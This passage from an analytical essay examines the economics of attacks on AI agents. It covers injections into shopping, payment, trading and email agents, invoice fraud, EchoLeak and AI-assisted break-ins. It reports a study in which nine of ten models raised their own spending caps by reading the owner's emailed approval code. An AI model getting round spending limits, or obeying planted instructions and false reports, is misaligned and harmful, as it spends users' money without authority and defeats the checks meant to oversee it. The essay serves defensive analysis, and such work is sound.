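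Louck and colleagues added a check that ties each item in the cart to the listing the user saw, and each request for payment details to the current customer. It blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. The third attack produces a consistent cart, so the check can only ask the user to confirm spending she hasn't authorized. She gets extra confirmation requests unless she has stated a budget. This attack also earns the merchant only the extra profit on the more expensive product, which the user may be able to return.

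Checks in ordinary code can have bugs. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) reported 33 flaws in three systems for agent purchases, 14 of them in AP2 v0.2.0. Hardening the model doesn't fix these flaws, because they don't depend on which model the agent uses. One lets two simultaneous requests redeem the same payment token. In Louck's tests of this kind of flaw, two processes running at once spent the same money twice in 30–57% of trials, depending on the timing.

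Three of the 14 AP2 flaws affect only the Python sample code. Eight affect both the Python and Go samples, and three come from the protocol's design, so Louck expects these eleven to persist in any implementation. That may be too pessimistic for the eight, because a bank that writes its own code might not copy the samples' mistakes. Louck confirmed only one of the 14 flaws against a running server and found the rest by reading code.

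One of the three design flaws is that AP2 doesn't enforce limits on payees. This seems to conflict with the protocol's text, which requires the credential provider to check the payee against the mandate's list if it has one. The flaw may concern mandates without a list. By default, none of the three systems restricted where an agent could send money.

### How nine of ten models raised their own caps

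A spending cap is of little use if the agent can change it. In the Cornell Tech and Yale study, which tested this, nine of ten models lifted their caps. Nobody had tricked them into doing so, although PYMNTS reported the study under a headline about tricking agents.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with access to an email inbox, the web and a cryptocurrency wallet from the stablecoin issuer Circle. The wallet held $10 in Circle's USDC and had a spending cap of one cent a day. The agent had to pay three invoices of one cent each, so it could not pay them all that day without a higher cap. The researchers ran the test 20 times with each model.

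Nine of the ten models raised the cap in at least one run. A model counts toward the nine whether it did this once in 20 runs or every time, so the figure doesn't measure how often models raised the cap. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried. It paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices.

Circle's service enforced the cap outside the model, but the weak point was the process for approving changes to it. The service accepted a new cap only with a code that it emailed to the account's owner. The agent could read the owner's email, so it requested a higher cap, opened the message and entered the code.

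The researchers also ran two versions with an attacker.

| Agent's task | Attacker's emails | Models that raised the cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoices | none | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the invoices | encourage it to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarize the inbox | pose as the user and request a payment | 5 of 10, which also paid the attacker |

The attacker's encouragement backfired with some models, which detected the injection and became more cautious. In the third test, most failures came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash failed once in 20 runs, while the newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models mostly resisted. Model hardening therefore seems to have protected some users when their caps failed to.

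The attacker requested only two cents, but an agent that can remove its own cap could send him the full $10. That would raise v a thousandfold compared with a cap of one cent a day. *AgentBank* (2026) warns of the same risk for agent wallets in general. Keeping a small balance in the wallet limits the loss even if the agent gets past the cap, as long as the agent can't add money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing caps, payee lists and time limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work when the software running the agent fails.

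After the researchers contacted Circle, it added a warning not to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes. Many people will want one assistant to handle both email and payments, and following this advice makes that harder.

Moving the codes to another inbox does not fully solve the problem if the agent can reach that inbox through the user's browser. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval system is secure if every message between the user and the payment service passes through a device the agent controls. The agent could work out what the user's approval would look like and send it itself, and the service could not tell the difference.

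Their solution is a phone app that shows the requested action, asks for a fingerprint, and signs the approval with a key that can't leave the phone's secure hardware. Emailed or texted codes and ordinary authenticator apps don't meet their standard. The app ensures that a person approved the action, but that person may not have read it.

### Card schemes and x402

Once a payment gets past these limits, the damage depends on who received the money and whether anyone can reverse the payment. Visa's system for agent payments, the Trusted Agent Protocol, lets a merchant verify which agent is contacting it, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. A hijacked agent would pass this check because it is still the user's agent. Mastercard's system, Verifiable Intent, keeps proof of what the user authorized. Louck and colleagues consider this proof useful for settling disputes but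 not for preventing the payment.

These systems are starting to reach ordinary users. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reported in June 2026 that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, works without a card network. Its name comes from 402, the web's code for "payment required". An agent asks a server for some data or a service, and the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet pays in stablecoins and the server delivers. This suits very small payments, for which card fees would be too high.

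| | Card payment by an agent | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payee's identity | a merchant whom an acquiring bank has accepted | a wallet address, whose owner may be unknown |
| Reversal | the user can dispute the charge | the recipient has to return the money |
| Effect on s | disputes and account closures reduce it | close to 100%, unless the issuer freezes the tokens |

An attacker would therefore prefer x402 if the agent offers both. Circle, whose agent wallets can make x402 payments, never gives the agent the wallet's secret keys, so an injection can't steal them. It can still make the agent request a payment to the attacker. AP2 also works with x402. A payee list in the AP2 mandate could keep an agent from paying an unknown address, but AP2 can't reverse a payment that goes through anyway.

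### Who bears the loss

US federal law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. A charge doesn't count as unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Dana gave her agent the card, so her bank could argue that the agent had her authority. She could instead dispute the $4 charge as payment for something she never received, but the attacker could reply that he did perform a compatibility check.

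Bank transfers and debit cards carry more risk for the customer. Under US rules, if she gives another person access to her account and that person spends more than she allowed, she bears the loss until she tells the bank to withdraw the access. If a thief obtained the access by fraud, the bank has to refund most or all of the money, provided she reports it in time. As with the British refund rules, it isn't clear which case a hijacked agent falls under.

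With stablecoins, the user usually bears the whole loss. Circle advises people who let agents trade automatically to commit only money they are comfortable spending. AI companies' contracts also commonly make users responsible for what they do with the service and limit the company's liability.

AP2 provides evidence for a dispute and leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss. Without such evidence, a dispute may be hard to settle. In August, Fortune (2026) described an agent that buys a shirt after its user asked it only to find one. The payment records show the purchase but not the user's request, and each company involved can verify only its own part. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions.

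| Party | When it may bear the loss | What it can do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| User | stablecoin payments, and transfers the bank considers authorized | set caps and payee lists |
| User's bank | refunds it owes and can't recover | decline payments that look suspicious |
| Attacker's acquiring bank | successful card disputes after the attacker disappears | reject him or close his account |
| Agent's developer | rarely, under common contracts | harden the model and build in limits |

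Developers can do the most to prevent hijacking but usually bear the least of the loss. Users can limit their losses if they know about the settings, but they can't make the model more resistant. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* recommends that agents come with a preset spending ceiling. Developers would have a stronger reason to include one if they had to share the losses, as British banks that receive scam payments now do.

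Insurance is another option. In April, Fortune (2026) described a proposed standard for locking up funds, filing claims and reimbursing users when an agent fails. Its designers expect pricing the risk to be the main difficulty. To insure against hijacking, an insurer would have to estimate p, which can change with each new model and each new attack. A cap that the agent can't raise gives the insurer a known maximum loss.

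## Gains that leave no payment to block

Spending caps and payee lists protect Dana from unwanted payments. They do little if the attacker profits from a purchase she wanted, a change in a share price, or a refund that a company sends him willingly, because her bank then has no suspicious payment to block.

### Steering an agent to a lawful seller

To steer Dana's agent to an overpriced water filter, a shop may not even need an injection, because ordinary advertising can be enough.

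In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much one sentence of advertising is worth. They showed a model two equally good products, added a sentence to one listing and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The table shows the resulting premiums for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
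| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% | 0% or less |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 15.1% | 8.0% |

If GPT-4o treated water filters the same way, a shop that mentioned 10,000 customers could charge about $6 more for a $50 filter and still win half the sales. That premium is more than the $4 compatibility fee. These estimates come from older models choosing between only two products, so the premiums may be quite different for a current agent in a real shop.

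Most of this would not show up in a success rate. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product nearly every time, whether the added sentence mentioned 10,000 customers or stated a neutral fact. But the neutral sentence was worth a price premium of only 2%.

Sellers can also have an AI model rewrite their listings. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) that one rewrite raised a product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, although the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of their experiments. Each page showed eight products, so if all had started with equal shares, the rewritten product would have sold 20–48% more.

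The marketplace itself can steer agents too. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks in nine simulated marketplaces, and each task had exactly one best answer. Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in neutral marketplaces, but in only 17.3% when the marketplaces used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and fees that appear late. The marketplaces made no false statements. Using all eight techniques at once is a stress test, but sponsored placement alone cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 100% to 63.3%. The position probably matters more than the label, since Allouah and colleagues found that agents prefer the top row but penalize products labeled "sponsored".

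Shopping more carefully helps protect a model from advertising, while training it to ignore planted instructions won't. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer, it bought the best of about 70 products in 90% of runs, up from 51.7%. With 2,112 products it failed in all 50 runs, each time because it stopped on the first of 88 pages. The researchers then had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough and knew the full price. It succeeded in 12 of 15 runs. The drawback is that an agent with these additions took about 2.6 times as long.

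### Penalties for sellers

Many of those who try to steer AI systems are ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies, none of them scammers. The prompts were hidden behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores this may favor the company weeks later. Free software for making these buttons is available, but Microsoft reports that the buttons' effect varied between assistants and over time.

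A business with a known name has more to lose from a search penalty than a scammer who can buy another domain for $10. Google prohibits hidden text and attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, and sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified in May that its existing spam rules cover AI responses.

Suppose a shop makes an extra $6 on each of 300 filters a month, or $1,800, by breaking these rules. If visitors from Google bring it $20,000 in profit a month, a 10% chance of losing them for a month costs it $2,000 on average, which is more than it gains. The penalty is weaker against a shop that gets few visitors from Google, and it doesn't stop a company from emailing people a "Summarize with AI" button.

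Advertising platforms can block the gains from click fraud more effectively than banks can. In this fraud, the owner of a website with ads uses software to click on them, and the platform owes him a share of what advertisers pay for each click. A bank would see only a normal payment from an advertising company, but the platform counts the clicks and usually pays weeks later, so it can cancel his earnings before he receives them. If he hijacked 10,000 agents and had each click one ad worth 50 cents to him, the platform could withhold the full $5,000.

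A search engine can't withhold income from a shop that cheats its way up the results, because the money comes from the shop's customers. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) followed 52 campaigns that used this tactic to sell counterfeit luxury goods over eight months. A search engine could reduce the number of visitors to these shops. In the profit equation, that lowers N, the number exposed, but doesn't change s, the share the seller keeps.

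Like advertising platforms, marketplaces that collect buyers' money and pay sellers later can hold back payouts from a seller who puts an injection in a listing. They also know whether the seller really has 10,000 customers. They have less reason to act against sponsored placement, because they sell it. Consumer law may help with some of the other techniques, since regulators already restrict misleading discounts and fees that appear late. Otherwise, users depend on their agent to search properly.

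### Moving a share price

An attacker can also profit from what an agent does to a market. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies an attacker who can only post text where trading agents will read it. The researchers tested an agent running on GPT-4o mini that received market data and news about a stock and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks.

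False information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for conventional injections that tell it to ignore its instructions. Two reports of about 30 words, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief's resignation, worked every time on all 15 stocks. The arrest report never worked when the researchers removed its named source or its sense of urgency. Newer models only partly solved the problem, as GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of tests with five strong attacks.

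A false report isn't strictly an injection, because it contains no instructions. The agent is supposed to trade on news reports, so a model that ignored every instruction from strangers could still trade on a false one.

Each agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. After reading a false report that encouraged buying, each agent bought $16,000–17,000 of stock. The attacker paid less than a cent to generate the text and almost nothing to post it. The agents don't send him any of this money, so to profit he has to buy the stock before he posts and sell it while they are pushing up the price.

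Wang and Saxena estimate that this front-running could earn about $10 per agent. They didn't measure this profit but calculated that a $16,000 order in a thinly traded stock moves the price enough to cost the buyer $5–20, which someone who already owned the stock could try to capture. The attacker in their experiments couldn't do this because they assumed he had no capital or brokerage account.

The profit grows in proportion to N only if the agents read the same post before anyone exposes it, react in the same way at about the same time, and control similar amounts of money. These conditions will hold only in part. When the researchers mixed false reports into ordinary news, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46–72% of tests. If 10,000 agents follow a stock, but only 10% read the post in time and 60% of those obey it, the attacker earns $6,000 instead of $100,000.

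He also needs a lot of capital. To sell $16,000 of stock to each of 1,000 agents, he must first own $16 million of it, and his expected gain is only $10,000. A 0.1% fall in the price before he sells would cost him $16,000. If the agents all buy within seconds, their combined orders push up the price, and he could earn more with less stock. But this works best in a thinly traded stock, where each order moves the price more, and few agents are likely to follow such a stock.

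Victims may not complain, because a user who has made money is unlikely to look for fraud. In a simulation of two months of repeated false reports, agents pushed into buying ended up an average of $1,309 better off than they would otherwise have been, though one stock accounted for most of that gain and the agents also took on more risk.

Market surveillance doesn't depend on complaints. The attacker has to trade through a broker, and investigators can look for accounts that bought the stock shortly before a false report and sold it soon after. Regulators can then seek to freeze the account or recover the profit. This lowers *s* in much the same way as a bank freezing stolen money. A $6,000 profit spread over several accounts could still escape notice. The attacker could also trade a cryptocurrency instead, on an exchange that doesn't check identities.

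Developers can reduce the effect of a single post. In one design, three models separately assessed the company, its share price and the mood of the news, a fourth combined their views, and a fifth decided whether to trade. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. Having three models debate before the trade only cut it to 74%. Wang and Saxena also propose limiting how much an agent can trade on unverified news. With a limit of $1,000, each agent would buy about a sixteenth as much, and the attacker would have much less to gain.

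### Talking a company's agent into a refund

In customer service, the company runs the agent and the attacker is a customer. He types his request directly to the agent, so he doesn't need to plant anything on a web page. If he succeeds, the company sends a refund to his card or gives him something that never appears as a payment, such as a better flight.

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested 100 such requests on five models across ten kinds of business. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

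| Business | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline | 56% |
| Hotel | 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

After adjusting for the kind of business and the judge, Zhang put the success rate at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The most effective technique, at about 26%, was to split a request into parts that each looked harmless.

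These models are more than a year old, and there were only about ten requests per kind of business, so the airline result may depend on how those ten were written. The test also ended after the agent's first reply. The agents had no tools and couldn't issue a refund, so a success meant only that the agent went along with the request.

The company controls the refund, so it can limit what a customer gains by fooling the agent. Suppose a customer asks for $300 back on a nonrefundable ticket. At a 56% success rate, he can expect $168 per request if the agent can pay whatever it promises. If ordinary software checks the ticket's rules before releasing any money, he gets nothing, even if he fools the model. A company that wants its agent to make exceptions could allow up to $30 per customer per year, which would reduce his expected gain to about $17.

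The limit per customer works well for an airline, which knows its passengers' names. A shop that accepts any email address would have to tie the limit to something harder to replace, such as a payment card or delivery address.

### Attacks that earn nothing

Some attackers don't want money. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. The group supported the Syrian government, so a threat to confiscate trading profits would probably not have deterred it.

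Vandals usually target agents with petty attacks, such as hidden text that tells the agents to delete files or return random numbers. *When Efficiency Becomes a Vulnerability* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible attack. The researchers planted text that made web agents reason at unnecessary length, which substantially increased computing costs. The agents still completed their tasks, so a user might not notice the attack until the bill arrived. If the text added 50 cents to each of 10,000 visits, users would pay an extra $5,000, none of which would go to the attacker.

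A site owner may attack this way to make AI visitors too expensive to send, and a vandal may do it because he enjoys the damage. The profit equation predicts neither attack, because v, the value taken from each agent, is zero. Blocking payments has no effect on either attacker. Higher prices for domains and accounts might discourage a casual vandal, but a site owner can put the text on pages he already has.

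Competitors are a partial exception, because a marketplace can punish them as it would any other dishonest seller. A competitor who plants the text in reviews on a rival's site may gain customers if agents start to avoid that site. Against other attackers, defenders have to make the model ignore the text or limit the damage when it doesn't. One way to limit the damage is to cap computing per task. If a purchase normally costs 20 cents to process and the agent has to stop at 40, the attacker can waste at most 20 cents per visit. But the agent may stop before it finishes, so the attacker can still ruin the task. Of these defenses, only model hardening prevents both the extra cost and the interruption.

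## Targeted attacks on agents with valuable access

A company's agent that can pay suppliers or read confidential files is worth far more to an attacker than Dana's agent, so he can afford to tailor an attack to that one company. The cost of preparation has kept such attacks rare, but AI is reducing that cost.

### Why targeted attackers need rare victims

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley compares a mass attacker with one who works on each victim individually. The mass attacker's costs barely depend on how many people he attacks. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk, notes that sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attacker who wants twice as many victims has to do twice the work.

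Herley illustrates the difference with Storm's pharmacy campaign, which sent about 350 million emails and brought in roughly $2,800. Suppose it also cost $2,800. For the same money, someone who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could attack 386 people, so the mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much as he does, the targeted attacker needs

Nₜ·Yₜ·Vₜ ≥ Nₘ·Yₘ·Vₘ

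Here N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for the attack, and V is the average value taken from each person who does. The letters t and m stand for targeted and mass.

Better persuasion usually can't make up the difference. In research that Herley cites, ordinary phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. Storm's pharmacy ads made only 28 sales, which a targeted seller could match by persuading 7% of his 386 people. But although Storm's greeting-card emails infected only about one computer per 260,000 messages, a targeted attacker would have to infect each of his 386 victims more than three times to match the total number of infections.

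An attacker who spends an hour on each victim needs victims who are worth more than average. He also benefits from avoiding what mass attackers steal, such as passwords and infected machines, because they supply more of these than anyone can use, which lowers the price. He can find better victims only if value is concentrated in a few people and he can tell who they are. Otherwise he would do just as well by choosing at random, and his victims would not be worth an hour each.

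Herley argues that wealth and fame are so concentrated that most people are safe from targeted attacks because they have too little of either. Herley says fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That seems too low, since Federal Reserve surveys imply a share well above 10%, but the argument only depends on a few people having much more than the rest.

Access is probably concentrated among agents too. Few agents can pay an $88,000 invoice, though many can buy a water filter. Attackers may be able to identify valuable agents easily, because employees list their job titles online and companies announce which tasks they have automated. They can also use an injection to ask an agent what it can access. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) includes finding out which tools and files an agent can reach among the common purposes of injections. An attacker could plant this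 question widely with little effort, then prepare a targeted attack only on the agents whose answers reveal the most valuable access.

### When AI does the tailoring

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) question whether tailoring an attack still takes human effort. They argue that, until now, attackers have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files because nearly everyone wants their files back, although some victims would pay more to keep a secret. Finding that secret used to require a person to read each victim's messages.

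The researchers tested whether a language model could do the reading. They used half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. From one employee's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that he was having an affair with a coworker, without being told to look for affairs. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

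They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the human work of checking the reports. To recover $90 from an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would have to earn an average of 9 cents per user. Human attackers rarely bother with such small programs, and they may rarely bother with unusual agent software either.

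Carlini and colleagues considered most of these attacks too expensive in 2025 but expected prices to fall. GPT-4o mini was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the Enron emails, at a hundredth of the price. In their experiments, they assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer, and they didn't try to collect money. The results therefore show that AI can tailor the attacks, but not that the attacks are profitable.

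AI tailoring is still too expensive for the cheapest mass attacks. Herley calculated that personalizing the Storm botnet's pharmacy ads would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 per email. A 300-token email written by Claude Fable 5.2 costs a little over a cent, about 600 times that limit. Even a model a hundred times cheaper would exceed it sixfold. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* describes the same problem with finding out the names of users' dogs to guess their passwords.

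The change is greatest for victims who are worth more than a spam recipient but not enough to justify hours of human work. If 1% of tailored attacks succeed and the attacker keeps 30% of what he takes, the average victim must be worth the cost of tailoring one attack divided by 0.003 for him to break even.

| Cost of tailoring per victim | Value needed per victim |
|---|---|
| $100, mostly human work | about $33,000 |
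| $1, mostly AI | about $330 |
| 1 cent | about $3 |

If the cost of an attack falls from $100 to $1, the attacker is no longer limited to companies and wealthy people. He can also target a household whose agent can spend its savings, so he doesn't have to choose victims as carefully.

A campaign that Microsoft found in August suggests that criminals are sending tailored attacks to many targets at once. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attackers sent more than a million emails, posing as company executives and asking accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. They tailored the emails to their recipients and added invented conversations with a supplier, and Microsoft saw signs that they had used AI. At Fable 5.2's prices, writing a million 300-token emails would have cost about $12,000, which an attacker could cover by keeping 30%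 of one $50,000 payment.

### A break-in for $168

AI can also do some of the technical work of breaking into a company's network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which the two OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of a simulated company's research systems without human help. The company's network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in.

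Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The test favored the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

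- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of a break-in.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software had no patches from September 2026 or later.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer ones.

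The simulated company was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. To succeed, the models had to obtain an encoded form of an administrator's password, but they didn't have to steal money or files.

The $168 covers the computing for one step of an attack under favorable conditions. A criminal would also need an equally capable model that doesn't refuse to help. Some systems remain difficult even for the models in this test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite.

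The result makes high preparation costs a weaker protection against targeted attacks, including attacks on agents. The earlier targeted attacker spent $50,000 on preparation and $10,000 on 500 tries. With a 39% chance of success and keeping 30% of the money, he needed a victim worth about $508,000 to break even. If he could prepare for $168 and pay only 50 cents in computing for each try, he would break even with a victim worth about $3,500.

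In practice, the attacker's savings would be smaller because he would still need money mules. As preparation gets cheaper, a shortage of mules may become the main limit on large thefts. Payment intervention would then matter more than it does now, but only against attackers who need a payment.

| Aim | What the attacker needs in the end | Where payment intervention can work |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | a bank transfer from the company | at the company, its bank and the receiving bank |
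| Extortion | a payment from a frightened victim, often in cryptocurrency | at the exchange, if he uses one |
| Espionage | information | nowhere |
| Sabotage | damage | nowhere |

### Invoice fraud

In business email fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints about this fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint.

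An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the thief can move the money on. In 2024 it acted on about 3,000 complaints of various frauds, involving roughly $850 million, and banks froze about two thirds of the money. That share is far higher than the 16% that British banks recovered from scams on consumers. But the team can help only when victims report a transfer quickly, so its cases are not typical. Even if all the frozen money had come from business email fraud, it would equal only a fifth of the losses reported from that fraud in 2024.

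This fraud has started to include injections. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a report that the email security company Sublime Security published on October 26, 2026 about an invoice campaign aimed at email agents. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The emails appeared to come from the target company's chief executive or co-founder and included an invoice for about $88,000 from a real cybersecurity company, with a 10% discount that was about to expire.

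Each email also contained text, invisible to people, that told any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and the invoice to an accounts payable address at the same company. Forwarding an email is a routine office task that didn't require the agent to pay anyone or reveal a secret, but it might make the invoice look like one the controller had passed on for payment. The attacker seemed to have researched each company, since the address included a version of the controller's username.

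Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognized the injection and recommended reporting it. There is no evidence that any company paid because of an agent. The visible email was already an ordinary fraud, so the hidden text cost almost nothing to add, as with the fake $3 license. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, also found emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

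The attacker still has to receive the money, so payment controls can stop this fraud whether a person or an agent forwards the invoice. Before paying a new supplier, or an existing one with new bank details, the company can call the supplier on a number it already has. The controller's agent can't bypass that check by forwarding an email. If the payment goes out anyway, the banks may be able to freeze it.

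Freezing transfers reduces the attacker's income, but cheap tailoring could more than make up for the loss. The invoice is worth $79,200 after the discount. If laundering costs half of that, the attacker keeps $39,600 from each payment that goes through. If banks freeze two thirds of payments, he averages $13,200 per payment.

| Research per company | Success rate needed if banks freeze nothing | Success rate needed if they freeze two thirds |
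|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 792 | 1 in 264 |
| $1 | 1 in 39,600 | 1 in 13,200 |

An attacker who cuts his research costs from $50 to $1 can therefore still profit while succeeding far less often, even after banks start freezing most of the money. The cost of the receiving accounts is harder to cut, and a money mule who receives $79,200 may be usable only once.

### Secrets and blackmail

Some agents are valuable to attackers because of what they can read. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 in Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email while answering an unrelated question from the employee, it could leak information it was using at the time. The employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything.

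Copilot had permission to read all the information it leaked, so McHugh distinguishes this kind of attack from one that persuades a model to break its safety rules. The attacker doesn't need the employee's password, because the agent already has access and can use it for the attacker. A leak from a chief executive's agent, which might reveal a planned takeover, is likely to be worth more than one from a new employee's agent.

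EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft fixed the flaw without finding any affected customers. The attack involved no payment that a bank could stop. A thief who stole files this way could sell them or blackmail their owner. Payment controls would affect him only when he tried to collect the money, and freezing it wouldn't recover the files.

Blackmail might become profitable for much smaller secrets. Suppose reading an employee's email costs $20 and one employee in 150 has a secret worth paying to protect. The attacker spends $3,000 on average for each secret he finds, so he has to demand more than that to profit. If reading becomes a hundred times cheaper, he spends only $30. He could also have the victim's hijacked agent search for the secret, and the victim would then pay for the computing.

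Someone afraid of losing a marriage or a job may be willing to pay in cryptocurrency, unlike most people who bought pills from spam. The victim may also lie if a bank asks about the payment, to avoid explaining the secret.

An exchange can refuse to send money to a known criminal's address. This can make extortion less profitable, but attacks may continue, as they did when ransomware payments fell.

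### Espionage and sabotage

Most criminals have to earn more than they spend, but an intelligence service has a budget to spend on getting information. In the profit equation, its s is close to 100% because it can use a stolen document without selling it or laundering the proceeds. The document's value may also be impossible to express in dollars. A government willing to spend $5 million to learn another country's negotiating position may consider a $500,000 attack cheap, even though the attack earns nothing.

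Higher costs still limit how many targets a spy agency can attack. With $1 million, it can attack 100 targets at $10,000 each, but only 25 if better defenses raise the cost to $40,000. It will probably still attack the 25 most important targets, so those gain the least protection. It might also bribe an employee if that costs less than hijacking a web agent.

Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis because they doubted that the models of 2025 would much help states, which already had the resources for sophisticated attacks. Later events suggest that AI is useful to states too. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025 as the first large-scale espionage conducted almost entirely by AI. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state attackers used autonomous AI against several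 government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026.

Booz Allen does AI cyber operations work for the US government and calls for more government investment in it, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as urgent. In both cases the attackers used AI themselves, and neither case is evidence that spies have hijacked a victim's web agent. But the cases suggest that states are willing to use AI in attacks that bring in no money, and an agent with access to government files would be an obvious target.

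A saboteur doesn't need to get anything back from the agent, not even information. An agent that manages a company's servers could delete them, and one that sorts security alerts could ignore a real attack. McHugh mentions malicious software, found in use, whose code contained a message meant to make a security company's AI report that the program was harmless. If this worked, the attacker would disable a defense without taking anything from the AI's owner.

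Regulators might seize the profit a saboteur makes by betting that a company's share price will fall, but they have nothing to seize from someone who attacks a hospital's systems during a war.

### Why a low success rate protects less

A mass attacker needs a certain share of his attempts to work, but a targeted attacker may need only one success. Suppose he attacks 1,000 companies at $418 each and fails at 999 of them. If he takes $2 million from the last one and keeps 30%, he still makes a profit of $182,000. Each failure costs him little when AI does most of the work.

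He can also keep trying the same agent, as the earlier calculation of repeated tries showed. How much hardening then helps depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, each failed try has a chance d of being noticed, and the company shuts him out once it notices one. If he never gives up, his overall chance of success is

p / [p + (1 − p)·d]

| Chance that a failed try gets noticed (d) | Overall success if p = 0.1% | Overall success if p = 0.05% |
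|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

If nobody ever notices the failed attempts, halving p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, only makes the attacker wait longer and spend more. A thief may run out of money, but a state can often afford to continue. If the company notices one failure in ten, halving p also halves the attacker's chance of success. Detection therefore makes hardening more effective, and a model that ignores an injection protects its user better if it also reports the injection. In Sublime's test, the models that recommended reporting the email did more to protect the company than those that never mentioned the hidden text.

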